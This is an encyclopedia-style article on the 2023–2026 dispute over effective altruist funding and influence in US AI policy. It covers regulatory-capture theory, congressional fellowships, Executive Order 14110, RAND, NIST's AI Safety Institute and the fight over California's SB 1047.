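# The backlash against effective altruist influence in US AI policy, 2024 to 2026

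## Effective altruism, AI safety and the idea of regulatory capture

The backlash against effective altruist influence in US AI policy is a political dispute that began in 2023 and reached the White House in 2026. Venture capitalists, Republican officials and friendly media argued that a small network, funded by donors from the effective altruism movement, had taken control of federal policy on artificial intelligence. They said the network supplied the research, think-tank staff and congressional aides behind warnings to Washington that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, and that the resulting rules served the donors, or the AI companies close to them, better than they served the public. In September 2026 the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and President Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, as Herb Scribner reported in *This obscure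 philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026).

Critics who accuse effective altruists of regulatory capture are applying a term from the economics of regulation, where "capture" has a fairly exact meaning, to a movement that originally focused on charity.

### From malaria to AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how money and careers can do the most good. It began around 2009 and spread in the 2010s through universities, philanthropy and online communities, then became influential in Silicon Valley. Its main causes included malaria prevention and farm animal welfare. Its best-known donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose 2023 fraud conviction badly damaged the movement's reputation.

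Effective altruists try to compare causes before choosing one, while most donors start with a cause they already care about. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving (2025) scores each cause on importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already gets) and tractability (how much more money would help). Lead poisoning does well on all three. It causes around a million deaths a year, and before 2024 it received only $10–15 million a year in philanthropy.

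The ranking changes a lot if future people count too. Longtermism is the view that protecting future generations, including from extinction, is a leading moral priority. If a disaster ended humanity, no later generation would exist, so even slightly reducing the probability of such a disaster can outweigh a large and certain benefit today. That argument also applies to pandemics and nuclear war. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) singles out AI on the grounds that a system smarter than humans would plausibly be better than humans at preserving itself and its goals, so its initial goals might last for a very long time.

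Many effective altruists never made this move and still give to malaria nets. Those who made it gave up the measurement that the movement had prized, since nobody can run a trial on the probability of extinction. Coefficient Giving concedes that formal cost-effectiveness analysis is less illuminating for goals of this kind, and its staff lean more on qualitative comparison. A fairly small group of people therefore directs a lot of money using their own judgement, which is part of what the critics object to.

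### Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker at the centre of the dispute, began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It has directed more than $4 billion to causes as varied as a malaria vaccine, cage-free farming and looser zoning. InfluenceWatch, a website critical of such funders, classifies it as "left-of-center".

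Coefficient Giving's interest in AI goes back to 2011, when GiveWell staff talked with the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, and with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major MIRI donor. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* attributes this partly to GiveWell's audience, which kept showing an interest in MIRI. Grants for AI safety began in 2015.

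In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016), Holden Karnofsky announced that advanced AI would be a major priority that year. He defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He made the full case in a companion essay, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where he put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. The two main dangers he described were that someone might misuse a very powerful system and that the system might pursue a goal its designers had specified badly. He thought a globally catastrophic accident was unlikely overall, but likely enough to matter given the stakes.

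In that essay, Karnofsky observed that most of the organisations then working on these risks had ties to the EA community, and he listed among his reservations that he might be in an "echo chamber". He planned to fund "pipeline building", including fellowships, to increase the number of people who understood the subject. He also thought that government regulation of AI would, at that time, probably do harm by slowing useful systems or driving research abroad. He worried that if his organisation paid people to talk about misuse, they would have an incentive to draw as much attention as possible and so make premature regulation more likely. Critics later alleged something quite close to this. The essay is good evidence that the funder foresaw how its money might distort the debate and went ahead anyway, but poor evidence that it planned from the outset to put AI under federal control.

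The policy side grew later. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports a 2024 commitment of $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Its separate *Request for Proposals* on AI governance offered one- to two-year grants, typically of $200,000 to $2 million a year, for work on policy, law and international coordination.

### The movement, the field and the companies

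AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. In this dispute, the term mostly refers to work on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Effective altruists funded much of the early field, but people can work in it without sharing their ethics, and industry funds some of it too. The Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies set up, runs an AI Safety Fund, and the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists projects at Morgan State University and the University of Toronto, among others.

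The AI companies are a separate matter, but some have ties to effective altruism (EA). Open Philanthropy reportedly gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Scribner, citing *Time*, notes that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had deep EA connections among its early staff and funders, although neither its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nor its president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist.

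Longtermist donors and AI companies can still have different interests. Coefficient Giving justifies its AI spending by arguing that companies underinvest in safety, because competition rewards them immediately for more capable systems while the risks are distant and fall on other people. A longtermist donor might be content for an AI company to sell less AI, or to sell it later, than the company wants. An engineer at Anthropic may be an effective altruist, a safety researcher and a shareholder, which makes it hard to tell which of these interests lies behind the engineer's call for a new rule. But a donor's support for a rule does not show that the companies want it, and much of the argument in later years did not establish that they did.

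### Effective accelerationism and techno-optimism

Some of the movement's opponents subscribe to effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", a philosophy that took shape online in 2022 and whose name plays on effective altruism. Its best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted as "Beff Jezos". Starting from thermodynamics, its adherents see life, markets and civilisations as processes that capture energy and grow more complex. They think people should help that growth along, including the growth of machine intelligence. They trust open competition to find and correct mistakes, and they fear control of AI by a few institutions more than AI itself.

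Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, set out the "techno-optimist" position in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He argued that technology and free markets are the main source of growth and the main way out of poverty and disease. He also argued that AI will save lives, so slowing it down will cause deaths, though the victims of caution are harder to see.

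Longtermists largely accept that last point about ordinary technologies, and Karnofsky expected the effects of AI to be good on balance. They disagree with accelerationists mainly about whether anyone could still correct a mistake with very advanced AI. If someone could, the accelerationists are right that trial and error works better than restricting the technology in advance. The Trump administration's objection was more practical. It argued that the safety worldview would make America lose the AI race to China.

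### What economists mean by capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler proposed that regulation is usually something an industry acquires and shapes for its own benefit, because the state's power to coerce is valuable. An industry may ask for subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products or help in fixing prices. Stigler thought limits on entry were usually better for an industry than subsidies, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. His example was the quota system for imported oil, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year.

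Stigler tested the idea on truck weight limits. Every American state had them in the early 1930s, and railroads had reason to want them low. He found higher limits where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where railroads ran long hauls on which trucks could hardly compete. Together these factors accounted for half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana favored railroads more openly, limiting trucks that served two or more railroad stations to 7,000 pounds while allowing 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one.

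Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, and a fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket argues that the article's most famous line claims too much. Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, later gave a milder version, in which drug-safety rules may do good on balance and still favour large firms, because they can bear the cost of compliance more easily than small innovators can. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the bank rules of 2010 as a second case, since many smaller banks left the market after them. An AI safety rule that would burden start-ups more than OpenAI would therefore be like many other safety rules, including good ones.

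Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, added a second party in 1983. He was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, and while reviewing regulations in the 1970s he had been surprised to find that companies sometimes feared the repeal of costly rules. He explained this with a story about Sunday closing laws. Baptists lobby for them on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because illegal liquor sells better when the bars are shut. Lee explains in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that money alone might never have passed the law, and that the moral case made it respectable. The two groups need not conspire, and the Baptists need not be insincere or even wrong about drink.

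Neither theory explains much about officials who simply come to agree with the people around them. James Kwak coined the term "cultural capture" for this in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014). He argued that regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as their own kind, people of higher status, and people in their social circle. In 2010, a bank executive mistook a visitor for a member of the new consumer protection bureau. The visitor replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for another bank regulator.

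Kwak was writing about Wall Street, but his description would fit a Senate office full of young policy fellows from the same few programmes reasonably well. Cultural capture is hard to prove because officials always have several reasons for their beliefs, and Kwak (2016) fully conceded this difficulty in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*. He also allowed that cultural influence is not always capture in the strict sense, since it may spread a reasonable view of what is in the public interest.

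### A test that could fail

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set out the strict sense. Capture, for them, means that an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards itself. Someone who alleges it should do three things:

1. State a standard of the public interest that others could dispute and show to be mistaken.
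2. Show that policy moved away from that standard and towards the special interest.
3. Show that the interested party meant this to happen, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Most accusations fail to meet the third requirement. Stigler was willing to infer a law's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss reject this because every rule benefits somebody. A motive is not enough either. They admit that such a strict standard may miss real cases, but think false diagnoses are more common.

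Capture comes in degrees. Under "weak" capture the public still gains from a rule, though less than it should. Only "strong" capture makes the rule worse than having none or calls for replacing the whole policy and agency. Firms can also use capture to weaken or remove regulation against the public interest, which is called "corrosive" capture. Carpenter and Moss name federal preemption, the use of federal law to override state law, as a favourite tool of deregulation under George W. Bush. The test for capture therefore applies equally to investors and chip makers who wanted fewer AI rules, although deregulation through elected bodies is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency on its own.

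A claim of capture also has to name what somebody captured. These are the federal bodies that matter most:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, develops technical standards and houses the government's AI testing institute.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in Commerce, runs export controls, including those on AI chips.
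- The White House technology staff, chiefly the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the president's AI advisers, coordinate policy across the agencies.

### Three different accusations

Critics of EA influence have made at least three separate charges, often in the same breath.

One kind of alleged capture is ideological capture by a donor network, whose members want the government to share their fear of catastrophe rather than to help them profit. Carpenter and Moss wrote mainly about industries, but they acknowledge in a footnote that activists can be captors if they value something, such as safety, more than the public does. This test is hard to apply because people disagree about what serves the public interest. A policy that takes the danger of advanced AI seriously serves the public if the technology might kill a great many people, whoever paid for the briefing papers, but it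 is a diversion if the danger is imaginary. One way to avoid taking sides is to ask what voters and their representatives have repeatedly supported, although that standard is also open to challenge.

Commercial capture is Stigler's theory applied to AI. It holds that large developers talk up the danger of AI to win licensing or testing requirements that smaller rivals and makers of freely downloadable models cannot afford. Evidence for it would show that companies lobbied for particular rules and that those rules then protected them. Whether the donors sincerely believe in the danger doesn't affect this charge. Yandle's story combines it with the ideological charge, with effective altruists as the Baptists and AI companies as the bootleggers, and Andreessen used it this way in 2023. The combined charge still requires that at least one AI company gained.

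The remaining charge is that the donors manufactured public opinion by paying for advocacy groups, polling and press coverage, and that legislators mistook the result for their constituents' own worries. This could be true even if no agency was captured. Carpenter and Moss would count a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if it harmed the public and someone caused it deliberately for private benefit. Critics would have to show that people would have worried much less about AI without the money. The same test applies to those who spent money telling people not to worry.

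## First reports and complaints, 2023 to early 2024

In 2023, before Republicans took up the issue, complaints about effective altruists in Washington came from a Politico reporter and the people he interviewed, AI ethics researchers, a socialist magazine and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Many of the critics Politico interviewed thought effective altruists were too lenient with technology companies, while Andreessen thought they would soon get the companies over-regulated.

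### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico published the first of several articles on Open Philanthropy's influence. He reported that the grant-maker was paying, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) went through Bordelon's list in a Fortune article, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer was leading the Senate's work on AI, and his three main partners, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a funded fellow. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licensing AI developers and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked in the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two of the committees that would write any AI law.

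Open Philanthropy had started the scheme itself. Its call for applicants offered training, mentoring and a fully funded post of six or twelve months, and it spent $2,869,940 on the 2022 cohort. Horizon then ran a similar programme with placements of one or two years. Most Horizon fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*. The arrangement appeals to senators because their offices get a specialist without paying the salary. Lazzaro traces it to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits cover such salaries.

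Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest and described the fellows as the AI industry's own staffers. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports Horizon's reply that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it did not screen applicants for ideology. Stretton's description was imprecise, because Open Philanthropy had donated to OpenAI but was not an AI company. Horizon's reply doesn't settle the matter either, because a funder that chooses the subject, the training and the mentors has a good deal of influence without asking applicants what they believe, and people who already worry about AI are more likely to apply.

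Lazzaro also called the influence covert, which goes too far. Open Philanthropy advertised the fellowship and published the fellows' names, and Horizon announced its 2023 placements. Still, a voter in New Mexico probably did not know who paid Heinrich's aide. Bordelon established where the fellows worked and where the money came from, but he did not trace any clause in a bill to a fellow.

For scale, Lazzaro notes that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. The comparison is imperfect, since fellows work inside the offices where lobbyists have to request meetings.

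### Executive Order 14110 and RAND

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI, about two weeks after Bordelon's first article. The order covered immigration, workers, privacy and discrimination as well as catastrophic risk. Section 4 mattered most to the later dispute. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make some AI companies report to the Commerce Department.

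The order required companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to report their training plans, their protections against theft, who held the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of their safety tests. It defined these as broad models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Until Commerce wrote a better technical definition, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. The order also directed NIST to write guidelines for testing models, and pushed federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only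 from suppliers that screened their orders.

The order created no licence, and section 4 gave officials no power to stop a release. Outside estimates at the time put every public model below the general threshold of 10^26 operations, so only the few companies with the most computing power might reach it soon. The order is therefore a poor example of large companies shutting out small ones, at least as Biden signed it. Critics could fairly answer that computing gets cheaper, and that officials who collect reports may later want to issue permits. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before it led to any permits.

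In December 2023 Bordelon reported that the RAND Corporation, a think tank best known for defence research, had helped to write the order. Much of what he found reappears in a 2024 letter to RAND from Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. According to the letter, RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and contributed especially to section 4. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had acknowledged the help days before the signing. A RAND spokesperson described it more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. The overlap could mean that RAND shaped the order, or that Alstott recommended measures officials were already working on.

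Open Philanthropy had meanwhile given RAND $16 million in two gifts, which Matheny could spend as he saw fit. The first, of $5.5 million, came in April 2023, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation*. The second, of $10.5 million, came in October, the month of the order, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation*. Matheny put the first into a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy said it made the gift because of his record at IARPA (the intelligence agencies' research arm), at a Georgetown University think tank and in the Biden White House. The gifts show that Open Philanthropy was backing the person in charge, but their dates don't show that it paid for the drafting.

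Matheny's connection to Anthropic looks worse. He was then also a trustee of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in overseeing it. VentureBeat reported that he left the trust at the end of 2023, although Cruz still listed him as a member nine months later. So when RAND helped draft reporting rules for frontier models, its president was helping to oversee a company that the rules would cover. This was a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, even though the rules added to Anthropic's paperwork and did not obviously favour it.

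People who knew these institutions disagreed about how far the influence went. An anonymous biosecurity researcher told Bordelon that EA funders had carried out "an epic infiltration". The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* describes accusations inside RAND that the organisation was pushing an EA agenda. Marek Posard, a RAND sociologist who considered both effective altruism and effective accelerationism unhelpful, told VentureBeat that RAND "is not set up" for anyone to push an ideology. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, said that officials had worked on AI risk long before "self-promoted" effective altruists arrived, and that nobody had duped them. By then he had co-founded a company that sold AI testing to the government, so he had his own reasons to take the risks seriously.

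### Critics on the left

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who formerly led work on AI ethics at Google, had attacked the movement in Wired in November 2022. She argued that effective altruist money was drawing researchers towards speculative catastrophes, while some of the same donors funded companies racing to build the systems they said they feared. She thought attention should go to harms that were already happening, including biased systems, the exploitation of data workers and the concentration of power in a few firms. She would have objected to any group of billionaires being in charge. In a 2024 paper with the philosopher Émile Torres, she traced both the hope for superhuman AI and the fear of it to the same family of ideas, which included longtermism and transhumanism.

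Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor who had advised Biden on competition, made a more limited complaint in the New York Times a week after the order. He wanted rules to start from harms that people could point to, such as using AI to impersonate someone. He thought rules based on speculative dangers might miss their target and help the dominant companies keep their position. Wu shared part of Andreessen's worry about incumbents but wanted much more regulation.

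The claim that distant risks crowd out present ones is intuitive. Ian Bremmer, the head of the consultancy Eurasia Group, told VentureBeat that once the end of the world is a realistic possibility, "every other kind of risk pales into insignificance". The executive order is evidence against a strong version of this claim, because it also covered civil rights, consumer protection and workers alongside the reporting rules. The claim is more plausible for Congress, which has less time, but the critics in Bordelon's reporting gave little evidence for the diversion they feared.

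Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* blamed the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown think tank that Matheny had founded with Open Philanthropy's money, for the October 2022 ban on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. CSET staff and alumni had written and spoken about using export controls to slow China's progress in AI, and some of them then held senior White House jobs where they could do it. This is good evidence that people from CSET wanted the controls, but much weaker evidence that effective altruism was the reason, since hostility to China was by then one of the few things the two parties agreed on.

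### Andreessen's bootleggers

Andreessen had published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023, four months before the Politico series. In it he recast Yandle's Baptists as people who sincerely believed that AI might destroy humanity, and the bootleggers as chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a small cartel of AI vendors and kept out start-ups and open-source software. He thought the bootleggers usually win because they know what they want from the law, while the Baptists are naive about how laws get written. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 banking law, after which the biggest banks grew.

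He also argued that universities, think tanks and donors were now paying some of the Baptists to worry about AI, and he advised readers to discount what those people said. This brought the donors into what had been an argument about companies.

On this account, sincere worriers serve as cover for companies that want protection. Andreessen had a possible example in OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models. But the account doesn't show whether a particular rule is protective or sensible. That depends on what the rule requires, and the one Biden signed did not require a licence. If having an interest is a reason to discount what safety researchers say, it is also a reason to discount what Andreessen says, since his firm invested in AI start-ups that stood to gain from lighter regulation.

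In October 2023, Marc Andreessen broadened his attack in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He wrote that a campaign to demoralise society had gone under names such as "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "sustainability". He thus opposed both the concerns of effective altruists and those of Gebru, who had criticised them.

### FTX and the OpenAI board

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 affected the debate for both sides. Sam Bankman-Fried's trial was under way when Bordelon's first article appeared, and the jury convicted him three days after Biden signed the order. FTX had also invested about $500 million in Anthropic, which linked the scandal directly to AI. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, which competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, told VentureBeat that people should question any worldview that provides "moral righteousness, for the massive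 accumulation of personal wealth". The fraud gave people a fair reason to doubt the judgement of a movement that had celebrated Bankman-Fried, though it was not evidence about whether advanced AI is dangerous.

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. The directors said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he had his job back. VentureBeat noted that the outside directors all had EA connections. One of them, Helen Toner, worked at CSET, and another, Tasha McCauley, had a post at RAND. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the board members' "religion" of effective altruism.

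That explanation spread widely in Silicon Valley, though it went beyond anything the board had said. Toner and McCauley later said the board had removed Altman because of his conduct towards it. The affair is also hard to reconcile with the theory that effective altruists were a front for the big AI companies, since directors with ties to the movement had removed the head of the biggest one, at great cost to its investors. It did show that people in a fairly small circle held positions of real power, and that they could use it abruptly and explain themselves badly.

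### Complaints about NIST

Biden's order gave much of the technical work to NIST, where the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023. On December 14 six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director about the institute's plans to fund outside research. They wrote that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and lacked the quality that comes from expert criticism. They asked NIST to hold grant recipients to ordinary scientific standards and asked for a briefing on how it would choose them. They also warned NIST not to rush, since good tests for AI systems might take years to develop.

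A release from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), quotes the letter at length. Neither the release nor Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) mentions the think tank RAND. That connection comes from Politico, which reported that NIST had planned research grants without announcing a competition and that RAND was a likely recipient.

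The signers of the December letter were not trying to close the institute. Two months later, three of them requested another $10 million for it: Haley Stevens, a Democrat; Jay Obernolte, a Republican; and Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024).

In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that staff and scientists were threatening to resign over the expected hiring of Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher with EA ties. They reportedly feared for the institute's objectivity. One source alleged that managers had rushed him through the hiring process, and the choice reportedly came directly from Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The evidence for this complaint is thinner than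 for the previous one. The story cited "at least two" anonymous sources with direct knowledge but did not say how many people had threatened to leave, and no NIST scientist spoke on the record.

The one outside expert it quoted on the appointment was Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists. He understood why scientists used to careful measurement would be uneasy about testing for "hypothetical risks", and said it would be a shame to lose them. But he also called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers that the order required, and thought quick hiring was worth celebrating.

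Raimondo confirmed the appointment in April. Christiano became head of AI safety, responsible for designing and running tests of frontier models for capabilities that might threaten national security. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* cites his pioneering work on training models from human feedback while running OpenAI's language model alignment team, and his founding of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The institute's seven-person leadership also included Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist who had written a book on how the philanthropy of the very rich can undermine democracy.

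## Venture capital and Republicans take up the charge, 2024

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Critics of effective altruism, who until then had mostly complained about grants and appointments, now had a bill to oppose. Two of the investors who fought it hardest endorsed Donald Trump while it was still being debated.

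### What SB 1047 required

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. The 10^26 threshold matched the one in Biden's executive order, but the cost requirement made the bill narrower. A state agency could revise the computing thresholds from 2027, but the dollar amounts would change only with inflation.

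Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, build in the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol that explained how the developer would test it for danger. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little supervision in ways that would be crimes if a person did them, and other similarly serious harms. The developer could not release the model if the risk was unreasonable.

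The bill also required developers to publish a redacted protocol, hire an outside auditor every year, and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. Companies that ran large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill did not require a licence, so a developer that judged its own model safe enough could release it without anyone's approval.

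In the California legislature, a bill's "sponsors" are outside groups that formally back it and often help write it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) lists three for SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, and Encode Justice, a youth group. The Action Fund was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that received funding from Open Philanthropy.

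Wiener amended the bill heavily in August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The main ones were these:

| Provision | June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid it |
| Civil penalties | Possible before any harm | Only for a violation that causes harm or an imminent threat to public safety |
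| Compliance statement | Under penalty of perjury | Signed, with no new criminal liability |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division, under a board of five | An existing state agency, with a board of nine |
| Fine-tuning | 3 × 10^25 operations, no minimum cost | The same, and a cost above $10 million |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

The most important change in August was to penalties. A first violation could cost a developer up to 10% of the price of the computing used for training, or about $10 million for the cheapest covered model, and later violations up to 30%. After the change, a developer with careless safety practices would pay no such penalty until somebody was hurt or in imminent danger. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that Anthropic had asked for this and says it significantly reduced the bill's protective power. Brookings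 slightly overstates the change when it adds that the attorney general could no longer sue before harm was imminent, since the final text still let the state ask a court for an injunction.

### The case against the sponsors

Dean Ball, a policy writer, made the fullest version of the capture charge in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. He wrote that the Center for AI Safety had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy and had drafted the bill "in all but name". In his account, legislators panicked after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and turned to EA-funded groups because nobody else had shown up. He wrote that the US Senate calmed down after hearing from more than 150 people with varied views, but California's legislature never did.

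Ball also pointed to Open Philanthropy's funding outside AI. It had given about $5 million to groups that want more housing built, including $500,000 to California YIMBY by the time that group sponsored a Wiener housing bill that became law in 2021. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a start-up that might have sold compliance services under SB 1047. After Pirate Wires, which published Ball's article, reported on the start-up, Hendrycks said he would divest.

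This is better evidence than anyone had produced about Biden's executive order. A group with EA funding openly sponsored the bill, and its director stood to gain from it, at least for a while. But Calvin, whom Ball quotes, said the center set up its lobbying arm after policymakers, including Wiener, made inquiries, so the senator was seeking help as well as receiving it. The housing grants show that Wiener and the funder had friends in common, but not where he got his opinions about AI.

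Ball's claim that nearly everyone relevant outside the EA community opposed the bill is weaker. The state Senate had passed it 32–1 in May. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported it. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building large models, later supported it too.

Others made the same charge. Garry Tan, the head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, replied "EA just doing EA things" to a list of the bill's EA-affiliated supporters (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). In a newsletter on From the New World, Alliance for the Future, a group that opposed the bill, linked the Center for AI Safety to Sam Bankman-Fried as well as to Moskovitz and Tallinn.

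### Arguments over the text

Most of the campaign focused on the bill's effects on start-ups and open-source software. In June, Y Combinator organised a letter from founders, which its policy chief called the voice of "Little Tech", according to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). The letter warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how others might misuse their software. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called this "categorically false". Perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so a wrong prediction would not have been perjury.

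In its 2024 reply, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made a more careful version of the argument. It argued that executives would have to swear to risk estimates that nobody could make precisely, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger. The objection was reasonable, and the August amendments removed the perjury clause.

The firm's claim that the bill would cover start-ups was weaker. It said many had raised well over $100 million, but a company can raise that much without spending it on computing for a single model. It also said the law would cover anyone who modified a covered model in any way, which Brookings attributes to a misreading of how the bill defined a "developer". The firm's concern about fine-tuning was valid until the $10 million minimum was added, because the June text set no minimum cost and let officials change the computing threshold later.

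Wiener was also wrong when he told both firms in July that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. The bill at that time let the state seek civil penalties even if no harm had occurred, which is why Anthropic wanted the text changed.

The bill's effect on open source was harder to judge. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote that the shutdown requirement would devastate open source, since nobody can switch off a model that other people have downloaded. Wiener said he never meant the requirement to cover such copies, and he amended the bill twice to say so. Brookings found the wording before August ambiguous enough to cause honest confusion. Even the final text might have discouraged some open releases, because a jury could decide that publishing a dangerous model without restrictions was careless. Brookings noted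 that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

Andreessen Horowitz also had money at stake, with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, including Li's. Lovely reports in *Lies and deception* that the firm hired one of Governor Gavin Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist, and that Li did not disclose the firm's stake in her company when she wrote against the bill. But Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, conceded that the firm was only one of several major opponents and perhaps not the most politically influential.

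### The large developers and Congress

Most of the largest AI companies fought SB 1047, although Andreessen's theory of bootleggers and Baptists predicted that they would welcome it. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reports that Meta complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because the dangers concerned national security and a patchwork of state laws would slow the industry. Its chief executive had asked Congress for a licensing agency fifteen months earlier. Anthropic at first withheld its support, then told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

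OpenAI may have preferred federal rules because it expected to have more influence over them, and it supported a bill to establish the US AI Safety Institute in law. That would be consistent with commercial capture of regulation in Washington. But SB 1047 is not an example of such capture, because the companies it would have protected from competition were asking California not to pass it.

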